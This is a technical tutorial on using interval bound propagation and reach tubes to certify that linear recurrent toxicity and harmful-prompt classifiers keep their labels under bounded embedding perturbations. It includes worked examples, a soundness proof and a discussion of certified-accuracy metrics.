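# Interval reach tubes for certifying recurrent classifiers under bounded input perturbations

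## Linear recurrent classifiers, bounded perturbations and intervals

A recurrent classifier labels a sequence, such as a sentence or a sensor recording, by processing its items in order and carrying a running summary from each item to the next. Developers use such classifiers to flag abusive comments and harmful prompts, among other things, and people who rely on them want to know whether a small change to the input could change the label. Interval methods can prove that it could not by replacing each uncertain number in the calculation with a lower and an upper bound. One pass through the sequence then gives an interval containing every final score that a change within a given limit could produce. If the whole interval lies on one side of the value that separates the two labels, no such change can alter the label.

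### The classifier

In a *linear recurrent classifier*, two equations describe everything that happens at step $t$:

$$x_t = A x_{t-1} + B u_t, \qquad s_t = C x_t + D u_t, \qquad x_0 = 0.$$

The vector $u_t$ is the input at step $t$. The vector $x_t$ is the *state*, a running summary of the inputs stored as a list of numbers, and the number $s_t$ is the *score*. The matrix $A$ determines how much of the old state carries over and how its coordinates mix, $B$ determines how the new input changes the state, and $C$ and $D$ turn the state and the current input into a score. The sign of $s_T$, the score at the last step $T$, determines the label, so the *decision boundary* is 0.

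Thapliyal (2026), in *Bounded Reachability & Jailbreak Detection via Contraction-Constrained State Space Models*, trained a small classifier of this kind to recognise toxic online comments, with a positive score meaning "toxic". (The paper's displayed recurrence has $x_t$ on both sides, a misprint for $x_{t-1}$ on the right; its introduction has the correct form.) Each of the 3,000 words in the vocabulary has an *embedding*, a vector of 32 numbers that represents it inside the model. The state has 8 coordinates, and the model processes at most 64 words. $A$ is therefore 8 × 8, $B$ is 8 × 32, and $C$ and $D$ are rows of 8 and 32 entries, which gives 360 coefficients, not counting the embeddings.

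In a made-up model where the state and each embedding are single numbers, let $A = 0.5$, $B = 1$, $C = 1$ and $D = 0$, and suppose the comment "what a mess" has the embeddings 0.2, −0.4 and 0.3. The state is 0.2 after the first word, 0.5 × 0.2 − 0.4 = −0.3 after the second, and 0.5 × (−0.3) + 0.3 = 0.15 after the third. The final score is therefore 0.15, and the label is "toxic" with a *margin*, or distance from the decision boundary, of 0.15. Each step halves the previous state, so the first word has weight 0.25 in the final score, the second has weight 0.5 and the last has weight 1.

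Linear recurrences are also the core of *state-space models* (SSMs), a family of neural networks for long sequences. In *Mamba*, Gu and Dao (2023) call an SSM linear time-invariant when its coefficients are the same at every step, as $A$, $B$, $C$ and $D$ are here. Their selective model, Mamba, computes some of its coefficients from the current input, so changing one word also changes the state's update rule, and the score no longer depends linearly on the inputs.

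### The perturbation set

"A small change" needs an exact meaning before anyone can prove something about it. Choose a number $\delta \ge 0$, the *perturbation radius*. For an input sequence $u$, the allowed sequences are

$$\mathcal{U}_\delta(u) = \{\,u' : |u'_{t,j} - u_{t,j}| \le \delta \ \text{ for every step } t \text{ and every coordinate } j\,\}.$$

Each coordinate of each input vector may move up or down by at most $\delta$, independently of the others, both within a step and across steps. For a 64-word comment in Thapliyal's classifier, 2,048 numbers can change. The matrices stay fixed, and the state still starts from 0.

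The definition treats all sequences in the set alike, however unlikely, including one in which all 2,048 numbers move in the most damaging direction at once. The perturbations apply to embeddings rather than words, and most points in the set correspond to no text. A guarantee at radius $\delta$ covers replacing one word with another only if their embeddings differ by at most $\delta$ in every coordinate.

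### Why sampling cannot settle the question

Testing many perturbations can fail to reveal that a classifier is vulnerable, as the made-up classifier shows. Its final score is $0.25u_1 + 0.5u_2 + u_3$, so at $\delta = 0.1$ the worst perturbation lowers all three inputs by 0.1 and the score by 0.175, from 0.15 to −0.025, which flips the label. If a tester draws each shift uniformly at random between −0.1 and 0.1, only about one draw in 384 changes the label, and a hundred draws miss every failure about 77% of the time. At $\delta = 0.08$, the largest possible drop is 0.14, which is less than the margin of 0.15, so no perturbation changes the label. A hundred random draws will therefore most likely show no label change at either radius, even though the classifier is vulnerable at $\delta = 0.1$.

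Exhaustive testing is impractical for longer inputs. Even if each of the 2,048 numbers in a 64-word comment could take only its two extreme values, there would be more than $10^{616}$ sequences to test.

Instead of drawing inputs at random, testers can search for misclassified ones with projected gradient descent, a standard method that repeatedly shifts the input in a direction that increases the error and then pulls it back inside the allowed set. *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) gives an example where this fails. The search ran for 200 steps from each of 10 random starts on an image of a handwritten eight, and the network still classified the worst image found as an eight. An exhaustive search then found an image within the same limits that the network classified as a two. *Set Propagation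 Techniques for Reachability Analysis* (Althoff, Frehse and Girard, 2021) describes the same difficulty with simulation in control engineering, which is good at exposing faults but gives no formal guarantee because nobody can run every scenario.

If someone proves that every sequence in $\mathcal{U}_\delta(u)$ has a final score of at least 0.01, the label is "toxic" for all of them, which no number of samples could establish. A proven lower bound of 0.001 would work just as well, because the bound does not have to be the best possible. It only has to be *sound*, meaning that it allows every value that can occur, though it may also allow values that cannot. Althoff and colleagues call a set with this property an over-approximation. However, a loose lower bound may fall below 0 when no actual score does, and the method then abstains, proving nothing either way.

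### Interval arithmetic

The interval $[a, b]$ is the set of all numbers from $a$ to $b$, ends included. Since a linear classifier only adds numbers and multiplies them by fixed coefficients, it needs very little of interval arithmetic:

- Addition adds the lower ends and the upper ends: $[1, 2] + [5, 7] = [6, 9]$.
- Multiplication by a positive number scales both ends: $3 \times [1, 2] = [3, 6]$.
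- Multiplication by a negative number scales both ends and swaps them: $-2 \times [1, 4] = [-8, -2]$.

The swap is necessary because a negative coefficient maps the largest input to the smallest output. Without the swap, the result would be $[-2, -8]$, whose lower end is above its upper end.

It often helps to describe an interval by its centre and its *half-width*, which is half the distance between its ends. The interval $[1, 4]$ has centre 2.5 and half-width 1.5. Multiplying it by −2 moves the centre to −5 and increases the half-width to 3. The half-width is multiplied by the coefficient's absolute value, so the coefficient's sign affects only the centre. When two intervals are added or subtracted, their half-widths add, even where the underlying quantities would cancel. For example, subtracting $[1, 2]$ from itself gives $[-1, 1]$, although $x - x$ is 0 for every $x$, because the rules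 allow the two copies of $x$ to take different values. The result is still sound, but wider than necessary.

### Boxes, reachable sets and reach tubes

A state usually has several coordinates. A *box* assigns an interval to each of them, so in two dimensions it is a rectangle with sides parallel to the axes. Its half-width is a vector with one number per coordinate. For example, the box $[0.1, 0.5] \times [-0.2, 0]$ has half-width $(0.2, 0.1)$. The perturbation set is a box with half-width $\delta$ in every coordinate at every step. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts*, also let the box's shape differ between positions in the sequence, so that it can enclose the embeddings of a word's synonyms.

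The *reachable set* at step $t$ contains every state that some allowed input sequence can produce at that step. Writing $R_t$ for this set, $R_0$ contains only the zero vector, and

$$R_t = \{\,A x + B v : x \in R_{t-1},\ |v_j - u_{t,j}| \le \delta \text{ for every } j\,\}.$$

This recursion is correct because the perturbations at different steps are independent, so any allowed input at step $t$ can follow any state in $R_{t-1}$. Linear systems also have a direct formula, which *Basics of Reachability Analysis* gives in general form. The formula multiplies the set of allowed inputs at each past step by $B$, then by $A$ once for each step since. $R_t$ is the set of all sums of one member from each resulting set.

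The reachable set is generally not a box. $A$ can rotate or shear a rectangle into a tilted parallelogram, and adding the effect of a new input gives the shape more sides. Control engineers have shapes that fit such sets more closely, such as the zonotope, which is a centre point plus a list of directions along each of which the set extends a fixed distance both ways. Zonotopes can be very accurate for linear systems, but Althoff and colleagues note that the list grows with every step unless the program simplifies it. A box needs only two numbers per coordinate, however long the sequence, but putting a new box around a tilted set at every step adds width that no real perturbation accounts for. This is called the *wrapping effect*, and Thapliyal overlooks it in calling the box calculation exact for all linear models.

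*Interval bound propagation* (IBP) carries boxes through a model in this way, one operation at a time, so that each box contains every value that can occur at that point. At step $t$, the matrices $C$ and $D$ map the boxes for the state and the current input to an interval for the score. The *reach tube* is the sequence of these output intervals from step 1 to step $T$. For "what a mess" at $\delta = 0.1$, it consists of $[0.1, 0.3]$, $[-0.45, -0.15]$ and $[-0.025, 0.325]$. Only the last interval matters for the label, and it contains 0. The earlier intervals help with diagnosis by showing where in the sequence the range of scores widened.

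"Tube" has a slightly different meaning in control theory. Althoff and colleagues define a reachable tube as the union of all states a system can reach during a span of time, whereas Thapliyal's reach tube has a separate interval of scores for each step.

### Where the idea comes from

The American mathematician Ramon Moore conceived interval analysis in 1958, as Eldon Hansen and Bill Walster recall in the memorial *Ramon E. Moore (1929–2015)* (2016). Intervals offered a way to track the error that accumulates because computers round nearly every number they handle. In the same memorial, Sergey Shary mentions earlier, scattered inventions of interval methods in Russia from the 1920s onwards, but none of them started a field. Moore's book *Interval Analysis* (1966) started the field, and it was the first to collect his own and others' results, according to Alefeld's *Ramon E. Moore and 45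 Years of Interval Analysis*. Moore was open about the method's weakness. Hansen and Walster recall that he quickly pointed out that the interval version of Gaussian elimination, the textbook procedure for solving linear equations, gave bounds that were much too wide.

The idea of following a set of states through time comes from control theory. Bertsekas and Rhodes (1971), in *On the Minimax Reachability of Target Sets and Target Tubes*, studied systems with disturbances known only to lie in bounded sets. They sought a guarantee under the worst combination of disturbances, and suggested treating nature as an opponent who picks them. Their tubes are sequences of sets within which a controller can keep the state, calculated backwards from the target. A classifier has no controller, and its states are calculated forwards from $x_0 = 0$. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification*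 (2026), a survey, describes the forward version, in which engineers prove that a system avoids an unsafe set by showing that the reachable set does not intersect it. For a toxic comment, the unsafe set is every score at or below 0.

Gowal and colleagues used interval bounds to train large neural networks for image recognition. Their networks were feed-forward, meaning that an input passes once through a stack of layers. Computing the bounds takes about as much computation as two ordinary passes through the network, which is little enough to do at every training step, and training adjusted the networks until the normally loose bounds became tight. On handwritten digits, where each pixel could change by up to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, they cut the share of test images without a verified correct label from the previous best of 3.67% to 2.23%.

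A recurrent model applies the same matrix $A$ at every step, so any uncertainty in the first word of a 64-word comment passes through $A$ another 63 times before the final score. Thapliyal applied IBP to linear state-space classifiers, aiming to certify the small "safety heads" that developers attach to language models to catch harmful prompts. Xie and Alanwar studied inputs with no length limit, as well as gated and selective recurrent layers, where the coefficients themselves become intervals.

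## Propagating the interval step by step, and why the result is sound

### Updating the lower and upper ends

Suppose that every state the classifier can reach at step $t-1$ lies in a box. Let the vector $\ell_{t-1}$ hold the lower ends of the box's intervals and $h_{t-1}$ the upper ends. The aim is to find a box for step $t$. If $u'_t$ is the perturbed input, coordinate $i$ of the new state is

$$x_{t,i} = \sum_j A_{ij}\,x_{t-1,j} + \sum_k B_{ik}\,u'_{t,k}.$$

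Inside the boxes for the old state and the input, each variable can take any value in its interval regardless of the others, so the smallest possible sum is the sum of the smallest terms. Multiplying by a negative number swaps the ends of an interval, so a negative entry of $A$ multiplies the old upper bound in computing the new lower bound, and the old lower bound in computing the new upper bound.

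To write this for all coordinates at once, split $A$ into two matrices. $A^+$ keeps the positive entries and has zeros elsewhere, $A^-$ keeps the negative entries and has zeros elsewhere, and $A = A^+ + A^-$. The input is simpler, because its interval has the same half-width $\delta$ in every coordinate. Moving coordinate $k$ by at most $\delta$ changes the sum by at most $\delta|B_{ik}|$, so all the shifts together change it by at most $\delta$ times the sum of the absolute entries in row $i$ of $B$. If $|B|$ is the matrix of absolute values and $\mathbf{1}$ is a vector of ones, the vector $|B|\mathbf{1}$ lists these row sums. The update is then

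$$\ell_t = A^+\ell_{t-1} + A^-h_{t-1} + Bu_t - \delta|B|\mathbf{1},$$
$$h_t = A^+h_{t-1} + A^-\ell_{t-1} + Bu_t + \delta|B|\mathbf{1},$$

starting from $\ell_0 = h_0 = 0$.

For example, for the row $(0.5, -0.2)$ and the box $[0.9, 1.1] \times [0.45, 0.55]$, the lower bound is $0.5 \times 0.9 - 0.2 \times 0.55 = 0.34$ and the upper bound is $0.5 \times 1.1 - 0.2 \times 0.45 = 0.46$. Without the swap, the result would be $[0.36, 0.44]$, which excludes the value 0.34 at the corner $(0.9, 0.55)$.

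Control engineers use the same rule in interval observers, programs that keep guaranteed bounds on the hidden state of a system while it runs. Dinh and Tran (2024) state it as a lemma in *Systematic interval observer design for linear systems*. They define the negative part as a matrix without negative entries and subtract it, so their formula has minus signs where the one above has plus signs. *Synthesis of Interval Observers for Nonlinear Discrete-Time Systems* (2020) gives a version for matrices and omits the proof because the result is standard.

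If $A$ has no negative entries, $A^-$ is zero and the lower bound depends only on earlier lower bounds. Interval observers traditionally rely on this property, so when $A$ has negative entries, engineers first look for coordinates in which it has none. Dinh and Tran give a systematic way to find such coordinates, but their method corrects the bounds at every step with measurements of the system's actual output, which are unavailable when certifying hypothetical inputs.

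Xie and Alanwar prove that a single step of the update returns the smallest box containing every state that the old box and the allowed inputs can produce. The wrapping effect appears only over several steps, when the old box already contains states that no allowed input sequence can reach.

### The centre and the half-width

The same box has a simpler description. Let $c_t = (\ell_t + h_t)/2$ be its centre and $w_t = (h_t - \ell_t)/2$ its half-width. Adding the two update equations and halving gives

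$$c_t = (A^+ + A^-)\,c_{t-1} + Bu_t = A c_{t-1} + Bu_t.$$

Subtracting the lower equation from the upper one and halving gives

$$w_t = (A^+ - A^-)\,w_{t-1} + \delta|B|\mathbf{1} = |A|\,w_{t-1} + \delta|B|\mathbf{1},$$

because subtracting $A^-$ turns its negative entries positive. Both recursions start from zero.

The equation for the centre is the classifier's own state equation, so the centre is the state that the unperturbed input produces. The input does not appear in the equation for the half-width, so two comments with the same number of words have boxes of the same size at every step, and only the position of the box differs. The half-width is also proportional to the perturbation radius $\delta$.

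The half-width is computed with $|A|$, which also removes the signs in $A$, so it adds up effects of a perturbation that partly cancel in the real classifier.

### From the state to the score

The score is $s_T = Cx_T + Du_T$, and the same reasoning applies to it. The centre of the final interval is the unperturbed score, and its half-width is

$$r_T = |C|\,w_T + \delta|D|\mathbf{1}.$$

The final interval is $[s_T - r_T,\ s_T + r_T]$. The last input affects the score both through the state and directly through $D$. The formula takes the worst case of each effect separately, even when no single input can produce both, which can only widen the interval.

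Thapliyal uses the endpoint update and derives the half-width recursion from it in an appendix, but the printed readout contains errors. It takes the state and the input from step $T-1$ instead of step $T$, and it labels the upper end of the score as a state. It also repeats the lower bound's $D$ terms in the upper bound, which makes the upper end too low by $2\delta|D|\mathbf{1}$. Code that followed the formula as printed could certify a harmless comment even though an allowed perturbation changes its classification to "toxic". The paper's separate formula for the width of the output interval includes the missing amount, so the omission is probably a misprint.

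### Three steps worked by hand

Consider a classifier with two state coordinates and one number as input at each step:

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & -0.2 \\ 0.1 & 0.4 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad B = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 0.5 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad C = (1,\ -1), \qquad D = 0.$$

The inputs are 1, 1 and 1, the perturbation radius is $\delta = 0.1$, and the correct label is the positive one.

| Step | Centre of state box | Half-width of state box | Score | Half-width of score | Output interval |
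|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0.5) | (0.1, 0.05) | 0.5 | 0.15 | [0.35, 0.65] |
| 2 | (1.4, 0.8) | (0.16, 0.08) | 0.6 | 0.24 | [0.36, 0.84] |
| 3 | (1.54, 0.96) | (0.196, 0.098) | 0.58 | 0.294 | [0.286, 0.874] |

At step 1 the old state is exactly zero, so the box comes from the input alone. Its centre is $B$ and its half-width is $0.1 \times (1, 0.5)$. At step 2, the first coordinate of the centre is $0.5 \times 1 - 0.2 \times 0.5 + 1 = 1.4$. The first coordinate of the half-width is $0.5 \times 0.1 + 0.2 \times 0.05 + 0.1 = 0.16$, where the 0.2 is positive because the half-width uses absolute values of the coefficients. The interval for this coordinate is $[1.24, 1.56]$. The endpoint form gives the same lower end, $0.5 \times 0.9 - 0.2 \times 0.55 + 1 - 0.1 = 1.24$. Since $|C| = (1, 1)$, the half-width of the score is the sum of the two half-widths of the state.

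The final interval is $[0.286, 0.874]$. It lies entirely above 0, so no perturbation of size 0.1 can change the label. The scores that such perturbations can actually produce cover a much narrower range. The last input contributes 0.15 to the final half-width of 0.294, the second contributes 0.09 and the first contributes 0.054. In this example, each step multiplies earlier contributions by 0.6.

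The half-width is proportional to $\delta$, so the same calculation applies to every radius. After three steps the half-width is $2.94\,\delta$, and the final interval stays above 0 as long as $2.94\,\delta < 0.58$. The method certifies this input for every radius below $0.58/2.94$, or about 0.197. At exactly $0.58/2.94$, the lower end of the interval is 0, which is not strictly on the correct side.

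The factor 2.94 depends only on the weights and the number of steps, so it also applies to other inputs. With the inputs 1, 1 and −1, the score is −0.42. If the correct label is negative, the method certifies this sequence for every radius below $0.42/2.94 = 1/7$.

### Classifiers with more than two labels

A classifier with several labels usually computes one score per label and picks the highest, so the certificate must show that the correct label's score exceeds each of the others. Bounding every score separately and then comparing the intervals is sound but looser than necessary. Gowal and colleagues instead combine the comparison with the last layer and bound the difference between two scores directly.

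Bounding two scores separately can make the method abstain when bounding their difference directly would certify the label. Take the box from step 3, and suppose one label has the score $x_1 + x_2$ and the other has the score $x_1$, where $x_1$ and $x_2$ are the coordinates of the final state. Without perturbation the scores are 2.5 and 1.54, a difference of 0.96. At $\delta = 0.2$ the separate half-widths are 0.588 and 0.392, which add up to 0.98, so the interval for the difference is $[-0.02, 1.94]$ and the method abstains. But the difference is $x_2$, whose half-width is 0.196. Bounding it directly gives $[0.764, 1.156]$, which certifies the first label. The separate bounds are looser because they allow $x_1$ to be high in one score and low in the other at the same time.

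### Proof that the interval contains every possible score

Let $u'$ be any sequence in the perturbation set, and let $x'_t$ and $s'_t$ be the states and scores it produces. The claim is that at every step

$$|x'_t - c_t| \le w_t,$$

where both the absolute value and the inequality apply to each coordinate separately. In other words, the true state is always in the box.

The proof is by induction. At step 0 the claim holds because $x'_0$, $c_0$ and $w_0$ are all zero. Now suppose that it holds at step $t-1$. Subtracting the recursion for the centre from the recursion for the perturbed state gives

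$$x'_t - c_t = A\,(x'_{t-1} - c_{t-1}) + B\,(u'_t - u_t).$$

The absolute value of a sum is at most the sum of the absolute values, so

$$|x'_t - c_t| \le |A|\,|x'_{t-1} - c_{t-1}| + |B|\,|u'_t - u_t| \le |A|\,w_{t-1} + \delta|B|\mathbf{1} = w_t.$$

The second inequality uses the induction hypothesis, the limit $\delta$ on the input, and the fact that $|A|$ and $|B|$ have no negative entries. With a negative entry, replacing a quantity with a larger one could make the result smaller. The claim therefore holds at step $t$, and by induction at every step.

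For the final score, the same argument gives

$$|s'_T - s_T| = |C\,(x'_T - c_T) + D\,(u'_T - u_T)| \le |C|\,w_T + \delta|D|\mathbf{1} = r_T.$$

Every perturbed score is therefore within $r_T$ of the unperturbed one, so if $|s_T| > r_T$, every perturbed score has the same sign as $s_T$. The argument requires only that $u'$ belong to the perturbation set, so one calculation covers infinitely many sequences.

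The same pattern works for much larger models. *TorchLean* (George, Cruden and colleagues, 2026) builds it into Lean, a proof assistant whose small core program checks each step of a formal proof. If the interval rule for each operation is sound, the whole calculation is sound by induction over the operations in the order the program performs them. This requires a calculation without loops, so *TorchLean* unrolls recurrent models of fixed length, and a 64-step classifier becomes 64 successive copies of the same update. Xie and Alanwar extend the induction to stacks of recurrent layers, going through positions and layers in turn.

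Textbooks sometimes call the underlying fact the fundamental theorem of interval arithmetic. Van Emden and Moa write in *The Fundamental Theorems of Interval Analysis* that nobody had established it rigorously, because people confused expressions with the functions they define. The distinction matters here because the final score is one function of the inputs but can be written as many expressions, including the step-by-step recursion and a single weighted sum of all the inputs. Interval arithmetic can return a different interval for each expression. All of these intervals contain the true range, but some are wider than others.

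Sound bounds can still be too loose to prove anything. George and colleagues tested their tools on 30 benchmark problems for networks that recognise handwritten digits. Interval bounds proved none of the 30 properties, while CROWN, a method that bounds each value with linear functions of the inputs instead of constants, proved 6. They also tested a much simpler digit classifier with a single linear layer. It labelled 349 of 360 test images correctly, and their checker confirmed robustness at a radius of 0.02 for 318 of those. The tasks are too different for a clean comparison, but with a single linear layer, interval bounds cannot lose precision from one layer to the next.

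### What the proof assumes

The proof requires the perturbed and unperturbed runs to use the same known matrices, so that subtracting one recursion from the other leaves only differences in state and input. In a selective model such as Mamba, the perturbation also changes the matrices. If the state matrix becomes $A'$, the subtraction leaves an extra term $(A' - A)\,c_{t-1}$, and the half-width must grow to cover it.

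The certificate must also describe the calculation that the deployed program performs. Programs may pad short sequences with dummy items so that all have the same length, and George and colleagues warn that a certificate made with the wrong padding convention is valid only for a different calculation. In the worked example, adding one zero input at the end lowers the unperturbed score from 0.58 to 0.04. Even if the padding cannot change, the final interval becomes about $[-0.136, 0.216]$, which contains 0. The certificate for three steps would be correct, but it would not apply to a product that pads its inputs to four steps.

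The only assumption about the perturbation is that no coordinate moves by more than $\delta$. The guarantee still holds if the coordinates' movements are linked, because linked perturbations are a subset of those the proof covers. The limit can also differ between words or coordinates. If the vector $d_t$ lists the limits at step $t$, then $|B|d_t$ replaces $\delta|B|\mathbf{1}$ in the recursion. For a change to one word only, $d_t$ is zero at every other step. In the worked example, a change of at most 0.1 to the first input alone gives a final half-width of 0.054. A nonzero $w_0$ accounts for an uncertain starting state.

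Inserting or deleting a word changes the number of steps and shifts every later word to a new position, so the new sequence is generally outside the perturbation set, even if the edit looks minor to a reader.

The proof assumes exact real arithmetic, but a computer rounds the results of most operations, so a bound only slightly above 0 needs further checking.

### Why only the final interval decides the label

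The label is the sign of $s_T$ alone, so an earlier interval of the reach tube may contain 0, or lie entirely on the wrong side of 0, without affecting the certificate.

In control engineering the whole tube usually matters, because a robot that hits a wall on the way has failed even if it reaches its goal. The algorithm in *Scalable Reachability Analysis of Linear Continuous Systems with Property-Driven Time-Step Adaptation* (2026) therefore checks every set in the tube against a safe region. If a set fails, the algorithm tries again with a smaller time step, which can give a tighter approximation. A text classifier can't use smaller steps, because each step is a whole word.

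Some classifiers need the earlier intervals too. If a moderation system blocks a message as soon as the running score becomes positive, guaranteeing that it never blocks a given harmless message requires every interval to stay below 0. Thapliyal also trained a larger detector for harmful prompts that averages its outputs over all the words before computing the score, so every step contributes to the label. The induction proves that the box is sound at every step, so for a linear model we can handle either case with the same boxes.

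### Cost

The endpoint form needs four matrix-vector products to propagate the previous box, because $A^+$ and $A^-$ each multiply both $\ell_{t-1}$ and $h_{t-1}$. The centre and half-width form needs only two, $Ac_{t-1}$ and $|A|w_{t-1}$, which is why Gowal and colleagues used it for the linear layers of their networks. They switched back to endpoints for increasing functions such as the sigmoid, where applying the function to both ends gives the new interval.

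In Thapliyal's small classifier, with 8 state coordinates and 32 numbers per word, an ordinary state update takes 64 multiplications for $Ax_{t-1}$ and 256 for $Bu_t$. Computing the half-width adds 64 more, an increase of a fifth. The vector $|B|\mathbf{1}$ is the same at every step, so a program computes it once. The amount of computation per word stays the same throughout the comment, which is why Xie and Alanwar find boxes attractive for inputs of unlimited length.

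A linear classifier with one fixed radius needs even less computation, because the half-width does not depend on the text. A developer can run the half-width recursion once with $\delta = 1$ and store the output half-width for each length from 1 to 64. To find the largest radius that the method certifies for a correctly classified comment, the developer then runs the classifier once in the ordinary way and divides the margin by the stored half-width for that length. This shortcut does not work for selective models, because in Xie and Alanwar's update for them, uncertainty in the coefficients adds a term proportional to the size of the centre. The program therefore has to compute the half-width afresh for every text.

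## What a certified, abstained or misclassified input means

### Four possible outcomes

Suppose four comments have the same length, so their final intervals have the same half-width, say 0.2. Human raters judged all four toxic, so a positive score is correct.

| Unperturbed score | Final interval | Does the interval prove that the label is stable? | Verdict, given that the comment is toxic |
|---|---|---|---|
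| 0.3 | [0.1, 0.5] | Yes | Certified |
| 0.1 | [−0.1, 0.3] | No | Abstention |
| −0.1 | [−0.3, 0.1] | No | Error already, and no certificate |
| −0.3 | [−0.5, −0.1] | Yes | Error under every allowed perturbation |

For harmless comments the signs are reversed.

The classifier labels the comment with score 0.1 correctly, but the method cannot rule out a perturbation that changes the label. The classifier mislabels the comment with score −0.1 even without a perturbation. The unperturbed comment belongs to its own perturbation set, so even a perfect method could not certify it as correct. Some allowed perturbation might correct the label, but the interval does not prove that one does. For the comment with score −0.3, no allowed perturbation corrects the label.

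An interval that has 0 as an endpoint, such as [0, 0.4], also leads to an abstention. Thapliyal's classifier treats a score of exactly 0 as harmless, so a toxic comment that reached 0 would get the wrong label. A harmless comment with the interval [−0.4, 0] would keep its label, but requiring a strict inequality on both sides keeps the certificate from depending on how a program breaks ties.

### Why crossing 0 does not prove a flip

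A sound interval may contain scores that no allowed perturbation produces, and these may be the only ones on the wrong side of 0.

The two-coordinate classifier worked out by hand above shows the method abstaining even though no allowed perturbation changes the label. With the inputs 1, 1 and 1, its score is 0.58, and at $\delta = 0.2$ the final interval is [−0.008, 1.168], which contains 0, so the method abstains. Multiplying out the three steps gives the final score as $-0.02u_1 + 0.1u_2 + 0.5u_3$. Shifting each input by at most 0.2 changes this sum by at most 0.2 × 0.62 = 0.124, so the true scores range from 0.456 to 0.704 and the label never flips. Flipping it takes a radius of about 0.935, but the method stops certifying at about 0.197.

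The interval for "what a mess" at $\delta = 0.1$ also barely crosses 0, but an allowed perturbation does flip this input's label. The method abstains on both inputs, although only this one is vulnerable. Showing that an input is vulnerable requires either the exact output range or an allowed perturbation that flips the label.

Next to the definition of certification, Thapliyal claims that if the interval straddles 0, some allowed perturbation flips the label. This contradicts the statement in an appendix that an uncertified comment may still keep its correct label under every allowed perturbation. The first claim would follow if the interval were exact, because its lower end would then be the score of some allowed input, and the classifier would label that input harmless if the score were at or below 0. When the interval is wider than the exact range, there may be no such input, so the statement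 in the appendix is the correct one for boxes in general.

Competition rules for verification programs reflect the same distinction. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest in which a program earned 10 points for correctly reporting that a property holds or fails, 0 for "unknown", and −150 for a wrong answer. Guessing therefore raises a program's expected score only if its guesses are right more than 93.75% of the time. When programs disagreed, the organisers accepted a claim that a property fails only if it came with a valid counterexample, which they checked by running the network on it. An interval that crosses 0 supplies no counterexample, so the answer it supports is "unknown".

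### Stable labels and correct labels

We can prove that a label is stable without knowing whether it is correct. *Availability Attacks Against Neural Network Certifiers Based on Backdoors* (Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz, 2021) defines a certifier as a function that returns 1 if it can prove that the prediction stays the same and 0 otherwise. By this definition, the toxic comment with the interval [−0.5, −0.1] is certified, although the classifier is wrong about it. Certifying that a label is correct as well as stable requires someone to supply the correct label.

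The share of predictions certified as stable can be much higher than the share that are both certified and correct. In *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026) certified an image classifier on ImageNet photographs, using a statistical method that runs the classifier on many noisy copies of each image. They certified the predicted category as stable for 70.06% of the images, but as both stable and correct for only 56.08%, so about one in five certified predictions was wrong.

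A deployed filter has no correct labels, and the text it receives may already be perturbed. Zargarbashi and colleagues apply the certificate to the received text. This works for the perturbation set used here because the set is symmetric. If the received sequence is within $\delta$ of the original, the original is within $\delta$ of the received sequence, so a certificate around the received sequence covers the original. Word insertions are not symmetric. If an attacker inserts words, the filter needs a certificate that covers deletions, because deleting the inserted words recovers the original.

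A certificate shows that a perturbation within the radius, if there was one, did not change the label. Lorenz and colleagues overstate this in one passage by writing that a certificate can guarantee that nobody manipulated the input.

A certificate also does not guarantee that the filter will certify nearby inputs. If an attacker lowers the score of the certified comment from 0.3 to 0.15, the label is still "toxic", but the new interval is [−0.05, 0.35] and the filter abstains. An allowed perturbation can lower the score by at most the interval's half-width, which is 0.2 in this example, so the filter certifies every perturbed version if the original margin is more than twice that, or 0.4.

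### More than two labels

When a classifier has one score per label, and $s_k^{\text{lo}}$ and $s_k^{\text{hi}}$ are the bounds on the final score of label $k$, the method certifies label $y$ when

$$s_y^{\text{lo}} > \max_{k \neq y} s_k^{\text{hi}}.$$

Label $y$ then wins even if its own score is at its lower bound and every other score is at its upper bound. The rule for two labels is the special case in which "harmless" always scores 0. Xie and Alanwar also require all the bounds to be finite, since a long calculation can exceed the largest number a computer can represent. The condition is sufficient but not necessary for $y$ to win.

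An input can be robust even when the score intervals of two labels overlap. *Robustness Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks with Abstraction Refinement* (Lin and Hong, 2026) gives an example in which the correct label has a lower bound of 0.18 and its strongest competitor has an upper bound of 0.21, so these bounds cannot certify the input. Lin and Hong then split the calculation into two cases, according to the sign of one value inside the network. The two bounds become 0.23 and 0.19 in one case, and 0.27 and 0.17 in the other. The correct label's lower bound is now higher in both cases, and together the cases cover every allowed input, so the original input is robust.

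With three or more labels, the method can sometimes prove that the classifier is wrong without proving which label it will choose. Suppose the correct label has the interval [0.1, 0.3] and the other two have [0.4, 0.7] and [0.5, 0.9]. The classifier will never choose the correct label, but it might choose either of the others, so there is no certificate of stability.

### Counting certificates on a test set

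In a hypothetical test set of 100 comments, the classifier labels 80 correctly. The method certifies 48 of these and abstains on the other 32. Of the 20 misclassified comments, 5 have an interval wholly on the wrong side of 0 and 15 have an interval that crosses 0.

| Measure | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without perturbation | 80 / 100 | 80% |
| Share of comments with a provably stable label | (48 + 5) / 100 | 53% |
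| Certified fraction among correct comments | 48 / 80 | 60% |
| Certified accuracy | 48 / 100 | 48% |

Papers differ in which of these they report. Thapliyal reports the fraction of correctly classified comments that were certified. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) reports certified accuracy, whose denominator is the whole test set. Lin and Hong ran their verifier on the first 50 samples of each data set, whether or not the network had classified them correctly, so their counts include samples whose label is stable even if it is wrong.

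The certified fraction can mislead when two classifiers differ in accuracy. If a second classifier labels 50 of the 100 comments correctly and the method certifies 40 of those, its certified fraction is 80%, higher than the first classifier's 60%, but its certified accuracy is 40%, lower than the first classifier's 48%. Certified accuracy is the certified fraction multiplied by the ordinary accuracy.

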